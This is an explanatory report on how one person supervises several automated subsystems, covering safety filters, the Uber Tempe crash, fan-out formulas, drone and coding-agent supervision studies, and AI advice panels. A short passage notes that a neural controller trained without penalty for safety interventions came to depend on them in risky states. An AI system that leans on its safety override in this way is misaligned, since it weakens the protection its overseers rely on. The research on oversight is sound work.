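For example, suppose the permitted approach speed in metres per second is the distance in metres divided by 500. The limit is then h = d/500 − v, where d is distance and v is speed. At 100 metres, the satellite may approach at up to 0.2 metres per second. If the network outputs 0.3, h would be −0.1, so the filter has to intervene. A switching filter might start a backup manoeuvre that moves the satellite away. An optimising filter would reduce the speed to 0.2 and let the inspection continue, which interferes less with the mission.

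The constraints that an assurance program enforces can also conflict with each other. The program covered 14, including keeping clear of other satellites, protecting sensors from the sun, charging the battery and staying in contact with the ground. The satellite may be unable to point its solar panels at the sun and its antenna at the ground at the same time. In the prototype interface, the operator therefore ranks the constraints beforehand by dragging them up or down a list, and can also change their values or turn some off. A timeline is meant to show when the program intervened and why.

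Having the operator rank the limits in advance, rather than with only seconds left, is a useful compromise between design-time rules and human supervision. Engineers decide how the software enforces each limit, and the operator, who knows the mission, decides which limit matters most. The ranking still has to suit whatever happens later.

Hobbs and colleagues tested the control and assurance software in simulations and laboratories, but left studies of the operator's interface for future work. During training, if the network lost no reward when the assurance program intervened, it came to depend on those interventions in risky states instead of learning to act safely. A verified override can therefore make the controller it overrides worse, unless engineers penalise each intervention during training.

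Run-time assurance settles conflicts between a subsystem and a safety limit, but it helps much less when two subsystems propose different safe actions. On the ship, both 12 and 18 knots are safe in open water, so a filter would pass either command and the cargo could still arrive late. The officer, or a coordinator with the right instructions, would still have to choose 14.4 knots.

### Conflicts that designers miss or settle badly

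A priority rule can fail in cases its designers didn't consider. A rule that always puts protecting the ship's engine ahead of holding its speed will fail in a narrow channel, where losing power can be the greater danger. The designers could add an exception for channels, but they might then need others for heavy traffic, an engine fire or towing another ship.

Six subsystems form 15 pairs, so designers who consider each pair in ten kinds of situation have 150 decisions to make. Ranking all six in a single list settles every pair at once, but the order is then the same in every situation, so the engine can't come first at sea and second in a channel. Designers have to choose between a simple rule that is sometimes wrong and a complicated one that operators may not be able to predict.

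A bad rule can also be harder to correct than an operator's bad decision, because an officer who chooses badly on one voyage can choose differently on the next, while software repeats the error on every ship that uses it until somebody changes the rule. The crash of an experimental car in Arizona shows how design decisions can leave a person to deal with problems the designers had not solved.

### The crash in Tempe

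On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe when a Volvo XC90 hit and killed her. Uber's experimental driving software was controlling the car, with one operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation of the crash as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

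The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the category changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

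Uber's engineers had decided in advance what the car should do in an emergency. The software first suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because the engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It could then brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but only if this would prevent the collision. If it would not, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

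These limits mattered in Tempe, where the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 23 metres from the point of impact, when the software recognised the emergency. Stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of about 8 metres per second squared. Police estimated that the car could average about 9 on that road, so immediate full braking might just have stopped it, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. Instead, the software waited a second, and the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

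The car also had Volvo's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which both switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Volvo and Uber explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brake module had no way to rank two braking commands if both systems sent one. This was complete inhibition in Kuchar's scheme. The designers settled the conflict by disabling Volvo's system, but Uber's software did not replace everything that system could do.

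Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its own system switched on, varying how Herzberg walked. The automatic braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. These figures are probably optimistic, since Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. Even so, the NTSB found that switching the system off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

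That left the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency. Uber expected her to watch the road with her hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. Video showed that for 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had placed her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact.

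The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly and doing too little to keep them from becoming complacent. Other factors were Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

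After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and emergency braking available while its own software was driving, which suggests that the original conflict had a better solution than switching one system off. The new software also kept an object's tracking history when its category changed, and it could brake hard to lessen an impact it couldn't avoid. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the revised version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

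A simple rule for handling two braking commands is to obey the stronger one. This would have let Volvo's system act in Tempe, but it would also have let either system's false alarms stop the car. Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The investigators did not say how many followed unnecessary braking. To set the rule well, designers need that figure, and they need to test the rule on cases like a person crossing where there is no crosswalk.

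## How many systems one person can supervise

Design rules can spare the operator some conflicts, but every subsystem still needs occasional attention. This limits the operator's fan-out, the number of subsystems one person can run at once without performance falling. An operator with a fan-out of three needs a colleague, a coordinator or a better design to take on a fourth.

### The basic formula

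Fan-out depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a system works acceptably when nobody attends to it, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to put it back on course. While one system runs unattended, the operator has NT minutes for the others. Each of them takes IT minutes, so the operator can attend to NT/IT others. Adding the first system gives:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

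Suppose every system needs two minutes of attention and then runs alone for eight. The operator attends to system A for two minutes, then to B, C, D and E in turn. After ten minutes, A has run alone for eight and needs attention again. The operator is always busy, so the limit is 8/2 + 1 = 5 systems.

The same limit follows from robot attention demand, Olsen and Goodrich's term in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* for the share of an operator's attention that each system takes. Here each system takes two minutes in every ten, or 20%, so five systems take all the operator's attention.

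*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) replaced neglect time with activity time, which is how long a robot makes effective progress after a command. Fan-out is activity time divided by interaction time. The change matters because machines differ in whether they work while a person is instructing them. A car is nearly always moving while its driver steers, but a factory robot stands idle while someone sets it up. If the five systems keep working while the operator attends to them, their activity time is ten minutes and the fan-out is 5. If they stop, their activity time is eight minutes and the fan-out is 4. The operator can still look after five systems then, but on average only four are working.

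Olsen and Wood preferred activity time because neglect time was hard to measure. They first tried to measure neglect time by putting a simulated robot in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. This consistently overestimated how long people would leave a robot alone. Users saw trouble ahead and redirected the robot early, or gave it short, easy goals because they didn't trust it with longer ones. Neglect time therefore depends on the operator as well as the machine. If the ship's officer distrusts an engine manager and checks it after three minutes, though it could run for eight, the formula gives 3/2 + 1 = 2.5, so the officer can run only two such systems.

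### Adding waiting time

The basic formula assumes that the operator responds the moment a system needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that systems often have to wait, for three reasons. The operator needs time to understand a problem and solve it, which Cummings and Mitchell counted as part of interaction time. The operator may be busy with another system, so that a queue forms. Or the operator may have lost situation awareness and not know that the system needs help. They added the last two together as waiting time (WT):

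fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With a neglect time of eight minutes and an interaction time of two, the limit is 8/2 + 1 = 5 vehicles. Adding a waiting time of two minutes lowers it to 8/(2 + 2) + 1 = 3. Cummings and Mitchell meant this as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many vehicles a person could actually control.

The formula works best for waits caused by lost awareness. An operator who takes two minutes to notice a problem and two more to fix it has spent four minutes on that system. When a system waits in a queue, the operator is working on another one, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time. The formula may therefore underestimate how many systems one person can supervise when most of the waiting happens in queues.

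Queues can form even when the operator has time to spare. The operator in the example can supervise five systems without delays only because each one needs help exactly when the operator is free. In a standard queueing model, the time a system runs alone and the time it needs help both vary randomly around their averages. With five systems and the same averages of eight and two minutes, the operator would be idle about 20% of the time, yet a system that needed help would wait about two and a half minutes on average. With three systems, the average wait would be about 55 seconds.

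Operators also perform worse when they have little spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Three systems that each take 20% of the operator's time stay below that level, but adding a fourth would exceed it.

### Why differing objectives lower the limit

Both formulas assume that the systems are alike and independent. The first assumption is easy to drop by adding up the share of attention each system takes. If the engine manager needs two minutes in every ten (20%), a cargo monitor two in every twenty (10%) and the route planner three in every hour (5%), together they take 35% of the officer's time.

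The second assumption is much harder to do without, because attending to one subsystem, even correctly, can create work in another. For example, if the officer slows the ship to cool the engine, the route planner's arrival time will be wrong. The officer then has to choose a higher speed for the afternoon, which may heat the engine again.

This lowers the limit quickly, as a simple model shows. Suppose again that each subsystem runs for eight minutes and needs two minutes of attention, but the officer also spends half a minute checking how each change affects each of the other subsystems.

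| Subsystems | Time for each interaction | Time to attend to all the others | Within eight minutes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | Yes |
| 3 | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | Yes |
| 4 | 3.5 minutes | 10.5 minutes | No |
| 5 | 4 minutes | 16 minutes | No |

The limit falls from five to three, although no subsystem has become less reliable or harder to use. A coordinator or a design rule that made the half-minute checks unnecessary would raise it back to five. When subsystems affect each other, dealing with those effects may increase fan-out more than improving any one subsystem.

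Interaction time can grow with the number of systems even when they are independent. Olsen and Wood divided it into four parts: deciding which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. A person takes longer to look over more robots, and finds it harder to switch between them when their situations vary more. Olsen and Wood found that giving the command was a minor part of the work with several robots, so quicker controls alone would not help much.

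It is not always worth using as many robots as one person can supervise. If one robot can get to a target as fast as three could, the other two add nothing, even if the operator could easily direct them. Olsen and Wood called this task saturation. Experimenters can mistake it for the limit of a person's attention, because in both cases performance stops rising as they add robots.

### Experiments with uncrewed vehicles

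Experiments have put the limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise at anywhere from one to twelve. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) reviewed many of these experiments in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*.

| Vehicles | What the operator did | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small reconnaissance aircraft | Managed both the route and the sensors, with sound alerts and some automation | One person could fully control one aircraft, and perhaps two if the automation was reliable |
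| Up to four uncrewed aircraft | Approved the automation's decisions, or had a limited time to veto them | Approval gave better performance and awareness, and higher automation made performance worse |
| Four, six or eight combat aircraft | Accepted, rejected or replaced proposed plans | The final design allowed four |
| Combat aircraft attacking air defences | Managed missions under low and high workload | Performance fell under high workload, and the estimated limit was five |
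| Search munitions | Set only high-level goals | One person could direct up to eight |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Managed only the missions | One person could control up to twelve |

The review attributes much of this range to which tasks the vehicles left to the operator. Controlling an aircraft involves keeping it stable, steering it along a route and managing its mission. An operator who must do the first two has little attention left for the third. The Tomahawk missiles flew and navigated by themselves, so the operator only had to manage the missions. The result for search munitions is less well supported because it assumed that the munitions could coordinate with each other on tasks such as finding targets, which was not yet possible in operational use.

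The figures can't be ranked because the tasks and the definitions of "control" differed between experiments. The results also differ on how much to automate. With up to four aircraft, requiring the operator's approval worked better than giving the operator a veto, but in other work by Cummings and Mitchell, a veto improved performance when operators were scheduling and carrying out high-level tasks. Requiring approval keeps the operator involved, but the operator must then decide on every action, and these decisions can accumulate as vehicles are added.

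In one of the experiments with combat aircraft, the proposals were usually right and operators came to accept them automatically. This led to more attacks on things that were not targets at the higher levels of automation. An operator who keeps up with every request from the vehicles can still fail to stop the mistakes that the requests were meant to catch.

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula with 12 people, nine of whom had flown aircraft. Each person supervised four simulated aircraft sent to destroy air defences. The aircraft followed their plans automatically, but participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, order each aircraft to arm and fire. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven plan changes and one with 13.

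Three people used each of four displays. One showed the schedule as a table, and another as a coloured timeline. A third added warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. With the fourth, the aircraft armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

Most of the waiting, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, happened because the operator hadn't noticed a problem. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue and 82 seconds for waits while the operator dealt with an aircraft. Typically, the operator forgot to order an aircraft to fire and left it circling, or let it fly into a danger area. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The drop was 36% even when the aircraft armed and fired by themselves.

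In the harder session, people performed worst with the display that gave suggestions, which was meant to reduce their workload. They became fixated on smoothing out busy periods that the computer had predicted, and missed what was happening at the time. Following a suggestion removed one clash in the schedule but sometimes created another. The aircraft were supposed to be independent, but they all depended on one person's time, so moving one aircraft's attack could interfere with another's.

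Only three people used each display, so differences between individuals could account for some of this. The simulation also ran several times faster than a real mission, which may have made it harder to keep up. Everyone had four aircraft, and Cummings and Mitchell calculated the limits from measured times without testing larger or smaller numbers.

### Developers who run several AI agents

Software developers now face a similar problem when they run several coding agents. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users at a Microsoft research organisation in June 2026. Eight of the 14 reported running three sessions at a time, the most common arrangement, and most people ran between two and four. Each person's maximum in their usual setup ranged from three to eight. One person had also given small, separate problems to 20 cloud sessions.

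Developers usually started a second session because they were waiting for the first. One said that with five or six running, they were almost always answering questions or redirecting an agent, so the work became full-time again. That developer had filled the formula's neglect time with other sessions.

Eleven of the 14 divided the code or tasks so that agents wouldn't touch each other's work, creating the independence that the fan-out formula assumes. One developer who let sessions overlap in the same code spent more time reconciling the results than it would have taken to do the tasks one after another.

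Developers also lost track of what their sessions were doing. They returned to a session and found that it had been waiting for an answer, or couldn't remember what they had asked it to do. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, the two signals that needed an immediate response. Some kept logs for each task, and others arranged their windows so that they could see every session at a glance.

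Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to do some of this work. Before the agents start, it shows which tasks depend on each other or change the same file, and suggests an order for them. It then logs each session and shows which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer. The developer still talks to each agent directly.

In August 2026, 16 developers tried ParallelPilot, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each had 20 minutes to complete six programming tasks with ParallelPilot and 20 minutes to complete six others without it. Half used ParallelPilot first. The tasks included a pair that changed the same file and a pair in which one depended on the other, so the agents' work could conflict.

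| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

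With ParallelPilot, throughput rose by 63%, and developers supervised about one more agent at the peak. Ratings for tracking and noticing improved clearly, but the small gains in the last two rows were not statistically significant. A test with 16 people could have missed a modest improvement in control, but control did not improve nearly as much as output.

The interviews suggest a reason. A developer can know that an agent has stopped without knowing whether its approach was sound. Some developers used to refresh their memory and work out what the agent had done each time they returned to a session. The display made this unnecessary, and one developer described the result as "giving up my internal representation". Another preferred to work without ParallelPilot, partly because they feared losing control.

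The gain in throughput is probably larger than developers would get in ordinary work. Participants did not have to review or merge the code, which can take up much of the time that agents save, and the researchers were testing their own product on colleagues. However, the test may also have understated the gain, because 14 of the 16 participants finished all six tasks with ParallelPilot and ran out of work. The test compared the whole package with no package, so it can't show whether the planning or the display made the difference.

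The number of agents a developer can supervise depends heavily on how much of their output the developer reads. Long and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that one user task leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output. At an average reading speed of 238 words a minute, reading all of it takes more than 13 minutes. If the agent needs ten minutes to produce it, the basic formula gives 10/13.4 + 1, or about 1.7, so a developer who reads everything can run only one agent. A developer who spends two minutes reading a summary instead can run six, but relies on the summary to include whatever matters.

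### Tools, agents and "brain fry"

Surveys can reach many more people than these experiments, but they measure the work less directly. In January 2026, Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, published in Harvard Business Review. They used "AI brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of the workers who used AI had experienced it.

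The survey is best known for a limit of three AI tools. Workers' self-rated productivity rose significantly when they went from one tool to two and rose less with a third, and Fortune (2026) reported that it fell among those using four or more. These ratings may differ from what the workers actually produced.

The limit applies to tools, not agents, as the original wording quoted in Elezea's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026) shows. The two are easy to confuse because the article also discusses the strain of overseeing agents, and at least one retelling gives the limit as four or more agents. Someone who uses a chatbot, a translation program, an image generator and a meeting transcriber is using four tools but may not be supervising any agents. A developer with 20 sessions open in one coding program is supervising 20 agents through a single tool. The survey therefore can't confirm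 that three agents is a natural limit, even though three was also typical in the Microsoft interviews.

iHeart's *Study Warns Overusing AI Can Give Workers 'Brain Fry'* (2026) reported that a high degree of oversight was associated with 14% more mental effort and 12% more fatigue. This fits the fan-out formula, in which the number of systems matters less than how much attention each one takes. An agent whose every step needs checking takes more attention than an assistant that drafts a note when asked.

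The survey compared different workers at one time, so it can't show that a fourth tool lowered anyone's productivity. People may add tools because they already have too much to do. Axios reported that early adopters who used multiple tools or oversaw multiple agents were most at risk, and Julie Bedard, who co-wrote the article, said that people regarded as high performers were among those affected. Such people may differ from their colleagues in workload and ambition as well as in how many tools they use.

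### Three different ceilings

These studies give different numbers partly because they measure different limits. An output ceiling is the number of systems beyond which adding another doesn't improve the joint result. A workload ceiling is the number beyond which the operator has too little time, or becomes too tired, to keep working well. A control ceiling is the largest number at which the operator can still notice a problem in any one system, judge it and correct it before it does harm.

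The control ceiling depends on the worst moment rather than the average one. If a storm makes all five independent systems need help at once, and each needs two minutes of attention, the operator fixes the first after two minutes and the others after four, six, eight and ten. If harm follows five minutes after a problem begins, the operator can prevent it in only two systems. The fan-out formula would still give five, because it calculates how many systems the operator can keep up with under the usual workload.

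Raising one ceiling does not necessarily raise the others. ParallelPilot increased output and made agents easier to track, but it did not clearly improve control. The operators who approved attacks automatically seem to have passed their control ceiling while the work was still manageable. Letting robots divide up the exploring, as the CSIRO team did, can raise output while the operator falls behind on checking what the robots find.

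The control ceiling is the easiest to exceed without noticing. An operator can feel tired, and a manager can see that output has stopped rising. But if nobody checks the agents' work closely, a defect may stay hidden until it causes trouble. Developers can miss defects even when supervising only one agent.

### Whether to limit the number of agents

Some people conclude that workers should cap the number of agents they run. The newsletter writer Alberto argues in *How to Stop AI Agents From Frying Your Brain* that human biology limits how many agents a person can follow. Attention and working memory don't improve with each new AI model, and they don't expand when a person starts more agents. He thinks better habits may help but won't remove the limit.

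He is right that attention is limited, but the number of agents a person can supervise also depends on how much attention each one needs. If each agent takes 20% of a person's attention, the limit is five. If better software reduces this to 5%, the limit is 20. The experiments with vehicles support this, since operators could control many more of them when they no longer had to fly or navigate. So does ParallelPilot, whose users ran more agents with less effort.

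The evidence for better tools is also limited, because most of it concerns output and workload rather than control. A tool can reduce the attention each agent needs by removing clerical work, such as searching through windows for a stopped session, or by giving the person less to examine. Both let one person supervise more agents, but the second may reduce the person's control over them. Cummings and Mitchell also found that an aid can increase the demand for attention if its users spend their time following its advice.

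A single cap for all work would therefore be hard to defend. Twenty agents fixing small, unrelated faults may need less supervision than two that are changing the same database. It is also unclear which agents a cap should count. A developer who instructs one orchestrator that starts ten agents could be running one agent, ten or eleven. Counting only the orchestrator would make the cap meaningless, but counting every agent might prevent developers from using software that saves them attention.

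Limiting the work waiting for a person would make more sense. A team could decide, for example, that no new agent starts while two finished pieces of work still need review. The number of agents would then rise when reviews were quick and fall when they were slow. This rule would work only if the reviews were thorough, since a developer in a hurry could clear the queue by approving everything. If agents can do harm while running, the team would also need a limit based on how quickly someone could stop them, and on a ship or in an aircraft that limit may be very low.

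## Whether people can tell which system to believe

An operator who has time to check every subsystem still has to decide what to believe. Two subsystems may contradict each other, or they may agree and both be wrong. One may also fail and leave the operator unsure about the rest. Researchers have studied all of these situations, mostly with tasks that had a known right answer, so they could count how often people found it.

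### When an alert and a display seem to conflict

Aircraft landing side by side on closely spaced parallel runways are nearer to each other than at any other time in flight. If one turns towards the other in cloud, the second crew has only seconds to react. It has two sources of information, a traffic display that shows where the other aircraft is and a collision alert that may command a manoeuvre.

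*Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) describes a simulator experiment in which airline pilots flew these approaches while another aircraft strayed towards them. On 382 of the approaches, a modified version of TCAS, the collision avoidance system involved at Überlingen, commanded a climb or descent. On 155 of these, or about 40%, the pilots did not climb or descend as fast as commanded. They had more near misses on these 155 approaches than when they followed the command.

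About two-thirds of the pilots reacted within the five seconds that TCAS allows, so slow reactions don't explain the result. Pilots who departed from the command were more likely to have turned away from the other aircraft, and may have felt that the turn was enough. On approaches where TCAS gave no commands, the pilots' own manoeuvres met its requirements only 25% of the time, so TCAS was commanding something most pilots would not have chosen.

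A more informative display made this worse. In some approaches, the display marked the other aircraft's normal approach path. All the pilots liked the marker, but they followed TCAS significantly less often with the new displays than with the standard one, and had more near misses.

A second experiment helps to explain why. Nineteen people, only two of them airline crew, watched a traffic display without alerts and pressed a button when they thought the other aircraft was straying towards them. On average, they reacted when it was about 1,350 feet to one side, whether it was approaching quickly or slowly, whereas TCAS estimates how much time is left. A gap of 1,350 feet closes in less than seven seconds at 200 feet a second, which could happen in the faster scenarios, but takes 27 seconds to close at 50 feet a second. In the faster scenarios, 42% of reactions came too late for any of the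 six available manoeuvres to work. Displays that showed the other aircraft's heading or projected position did not change how people judged the danger.

A pilot who checks a correct alert against the display may therefore see an aircraft that still looks safely off to the side. Pritchett and Hansman pointed out that a pilot who does this is treating a command as one more piece of information. The 40% figure may understate how often pilots make this check, since some may check the command and then follow it.

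The third experiment tested whether drawing the rule that triggers the alert on the display would remove the apparent conflict. It compared two rules. The simpler one gives an alert when the other aircraft enters a fixed strip of airspace between the two approach paths, which is close to how people judged the danger themselves. The other, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the aircraft's position, heading, speed and bank to estimate the probability of a collision. It detects fast approaches earlier and gives fewer false alarms.

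Twelve people, none of them airline crew, tried every combination of display and alert. Without alerts, their reactions moved towards whichever rule the display showed. When the alerts followed the MIT rule, their reactions were closest to the alerts if the display showed the same rule and furthest from them if it showed the strip, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Pritchett's *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* found the same pattern in a larger experiment with 45 people, this time with significant effects. However, people usually reacted after both rules would have given an alert, so Pritchett couldn't tell whether the MIT display had led them to use its rule or simply prompted them to react sooner. People also still strongly preferred the strip. Their reactions matched alerts based on the strip much more closely than alerts based on the MIT rule, even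 when the display supported the alert in both cases.

The same conflict could arise on a ship. Suppose the engine manager warns of overheating because the temperature is rising quickly, while the gauge beside it still shows a normal temperature. Both are correct, but the gauge gives the officer a reason to ignore the warning. A display of the time left before the engine reaches its temperature limit would support the warning.

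Some rules are too complicated to display this way. The MIT boundary changes shape every second, which could distract a pilot when distraction is most dangerous. Pritchett and Hansman suggested that such complexity may limit where designers can use alerting systems. The alternative is to require pilots to follow the alert, as the rules for TCAS now do.

### Advice from a panel of AI systems

People usually have more time to consider advice from AI systems, and can easily ask several. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested whether asking several helps. Their 348 participants, recruited online in Japan, each judged 50 cases on one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Participants gave an answer, read advice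 from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. Every adviser was right in exactly 70% of cases, while participants' first answers were right in 64% on average.

Three advisers were better than one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

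The advisers' level of agreement mattered more than their number. The table covers panels of three advisers, in cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | What the participant did | All three advisers agreed | One adviser dissented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | Switched to a correct majority | 90% | 46% |
| Income | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority | 21% | 60% |
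| Reoffending | Switched to a correct majority | 54% | 31% |
| Reoffending | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | Switched to a correct majority | 59% | 37% |
| Dating | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority | 32% | 65% |

Unanimous advice therefore corrected more of people's mistakes but also led them to abandon more correct answers. On the income task, participants who were right when all three advisers were wrong gave up their answer about four times in five. This overreliance did little harm overall because unanimous panels were usually right.

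In panels of five advisers, a single dissenter reduced the share of people who switched to the majority's answer from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. The effect on the income task was not significant. Advice still improved accuracy on all three tasks when the panel split four to one. When it split three to two, accuracy did not improve, and people became less confident on the income and reoffending tasks. Several participants wrote that disagreement among the advisers confused them.

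Tsuchiya and Baba also gave three advisers names, photographs of faces and a conversational style, and tested them on 88 of the participants. Accuracy and reliance did not change significantly on any task. People felt more in control of their decisions on the income task and found the advice more useful on the dating task. On the income task, people who felt more pressure from these advisers switched to the advisers' answer more often, but this correlation comes from only 30 people.

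### When people see agreement and disagreement inside one system

In the panel experiment, agreement was a reasonable sign that the advice was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) studied a case where it was not. They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Three car experts had decided the right answers. The language model GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times, once from its photographs, once from its specifications and once from both. Some participants saw only the assessment based on both, and others saw all three.

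The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two separate assessments agreed. Agreement therefore gave participants no information about whether to follow the advice.

| Separate assessments | What the participant did | Saw only the combined advice | Saw all three assessments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed | Followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
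| Agreed | Rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | Followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Disagreed | Rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Participants who saw the two assessments agree became more willing to follow the combined advice, whether or not it was correct, but seeing the assessments disagree made almost no difference.

It is unclear whether people ignored a useful warning. Mishra and colleagues suggest that disagreement held some information about errors, and participants rejected wrong advice more often when the assessments disagreed (46.5%) than when they agreed (31.2%). But this comparison depends on only eight wrongly assessed cars of each kind, and the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers compared cars instead of individual decisions. A similar gap appeared among participants who couldn't see the disagreement, so the cars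 on which the assessments disagreed may have been easier to judge. Participants also never learned whether they were right, so they couldn't discover what disagreement meant.

Some participants also saw a written explanation with each assessment. They did best, judging 66.9% of the cars correctly, but would have reached 75% by following the advice every time. The fuller display raised accuracy by making people follow a system more accurate than they were, and did not help them detect its mistakes. The same display could have lowered accuracy if the system had been less accurate than its users.

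An earlier study, *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), found that people do react to disagreement when it comes from a separate adviser. In its first experiment, 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI model that was right about 15 of them. Those who also saw another person's opinion followed the model less, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Their decisions took longer and were no more accurate overall. A second experiment, with 516 people, gave similar results even when the second opinion supposedly came from another AI model.

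Disagreement from a second adviser can be a poor guide to when a good adviser is wrong. If the second adviser is right 60% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the model, it will disagree on about six of the 15 reviews that the model judges correctly and about three of the five that the model gets wrong. Someone who abandons the model at every disagreement will therefore fix about three errors and create about six.

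Lu and colleagues then let 336 people decide whether to ask for a second opinion. Compared with similar people who had no second opinions, those who asked at least once followed wrong advice less often and were no more likely to reject correct advice. This happened only when the second opinions agreed with the model fairly often. The results are promising for an operator who can tell when something looks wrong, but people who chose to ask may have been more careful to begin with.

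The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. In the car experiment, the system had already combined the conflicting assessments into a recommendation, so participants may have assumed that it had resolved the conflict. Participants in the film-review study had to resolve the conflict themselves. To make disagreement more useful, Mishra and colleagues proposed showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, explaining why they conflict and stating how much less reliable the advice is then. Stating this would help only if the designers had measured the difference in reliability.

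### Why agreement can be weak evidence

The value of agreement between two systems depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two systems each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 80 right. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about 4 questions (20% × 20% of 100). If they use the same data or model, they may both be wrong on many more.

| Questions both get wrong | Both right | They disagree | Chance that an answer they agree on is right |
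| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (independent errors) | 64 | 32 | 64 / 68 = 94% |
| 10 | 70 | 20 | 70 / 80 = 88% |
| 15 | 75 | 10 | 75 / 90 = 83% |
| 20 (identical errors) | 80 | 0 | 80 / 100 = 80% |

In the last row, the two systems agree on every question, but the second adds nothing. As the systems share more errors, they agree more often, and their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. An operator who sees only the answers can easily mistake this increased agreement for greater reliability.

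Shared errors can also mislead an operator who follows the majority. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and three systems are each 80% reliable. Two systems that always make the same errors give one answer, and a third, whose errors are independent, gives the other. The evidence is evenly balanced because the second matching answer adds no information, but the operator would choose the answer that two systems gave.

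Both of the recent AI experiments used related advisers. Mishra and colleagues called the same language model three times and acknowledged that its assessments could share knowledge, assumptions and errors. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers were decision trees, simple prediction programs, from a single collection trained on the same 500 cases. If advisers were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, the majority would be right 84% of the time with five advisers and 78% with three. Shared errors reduce the gain from a larger panel. This, along with the confusion that participants described, may partly explain why five advisers did not help.

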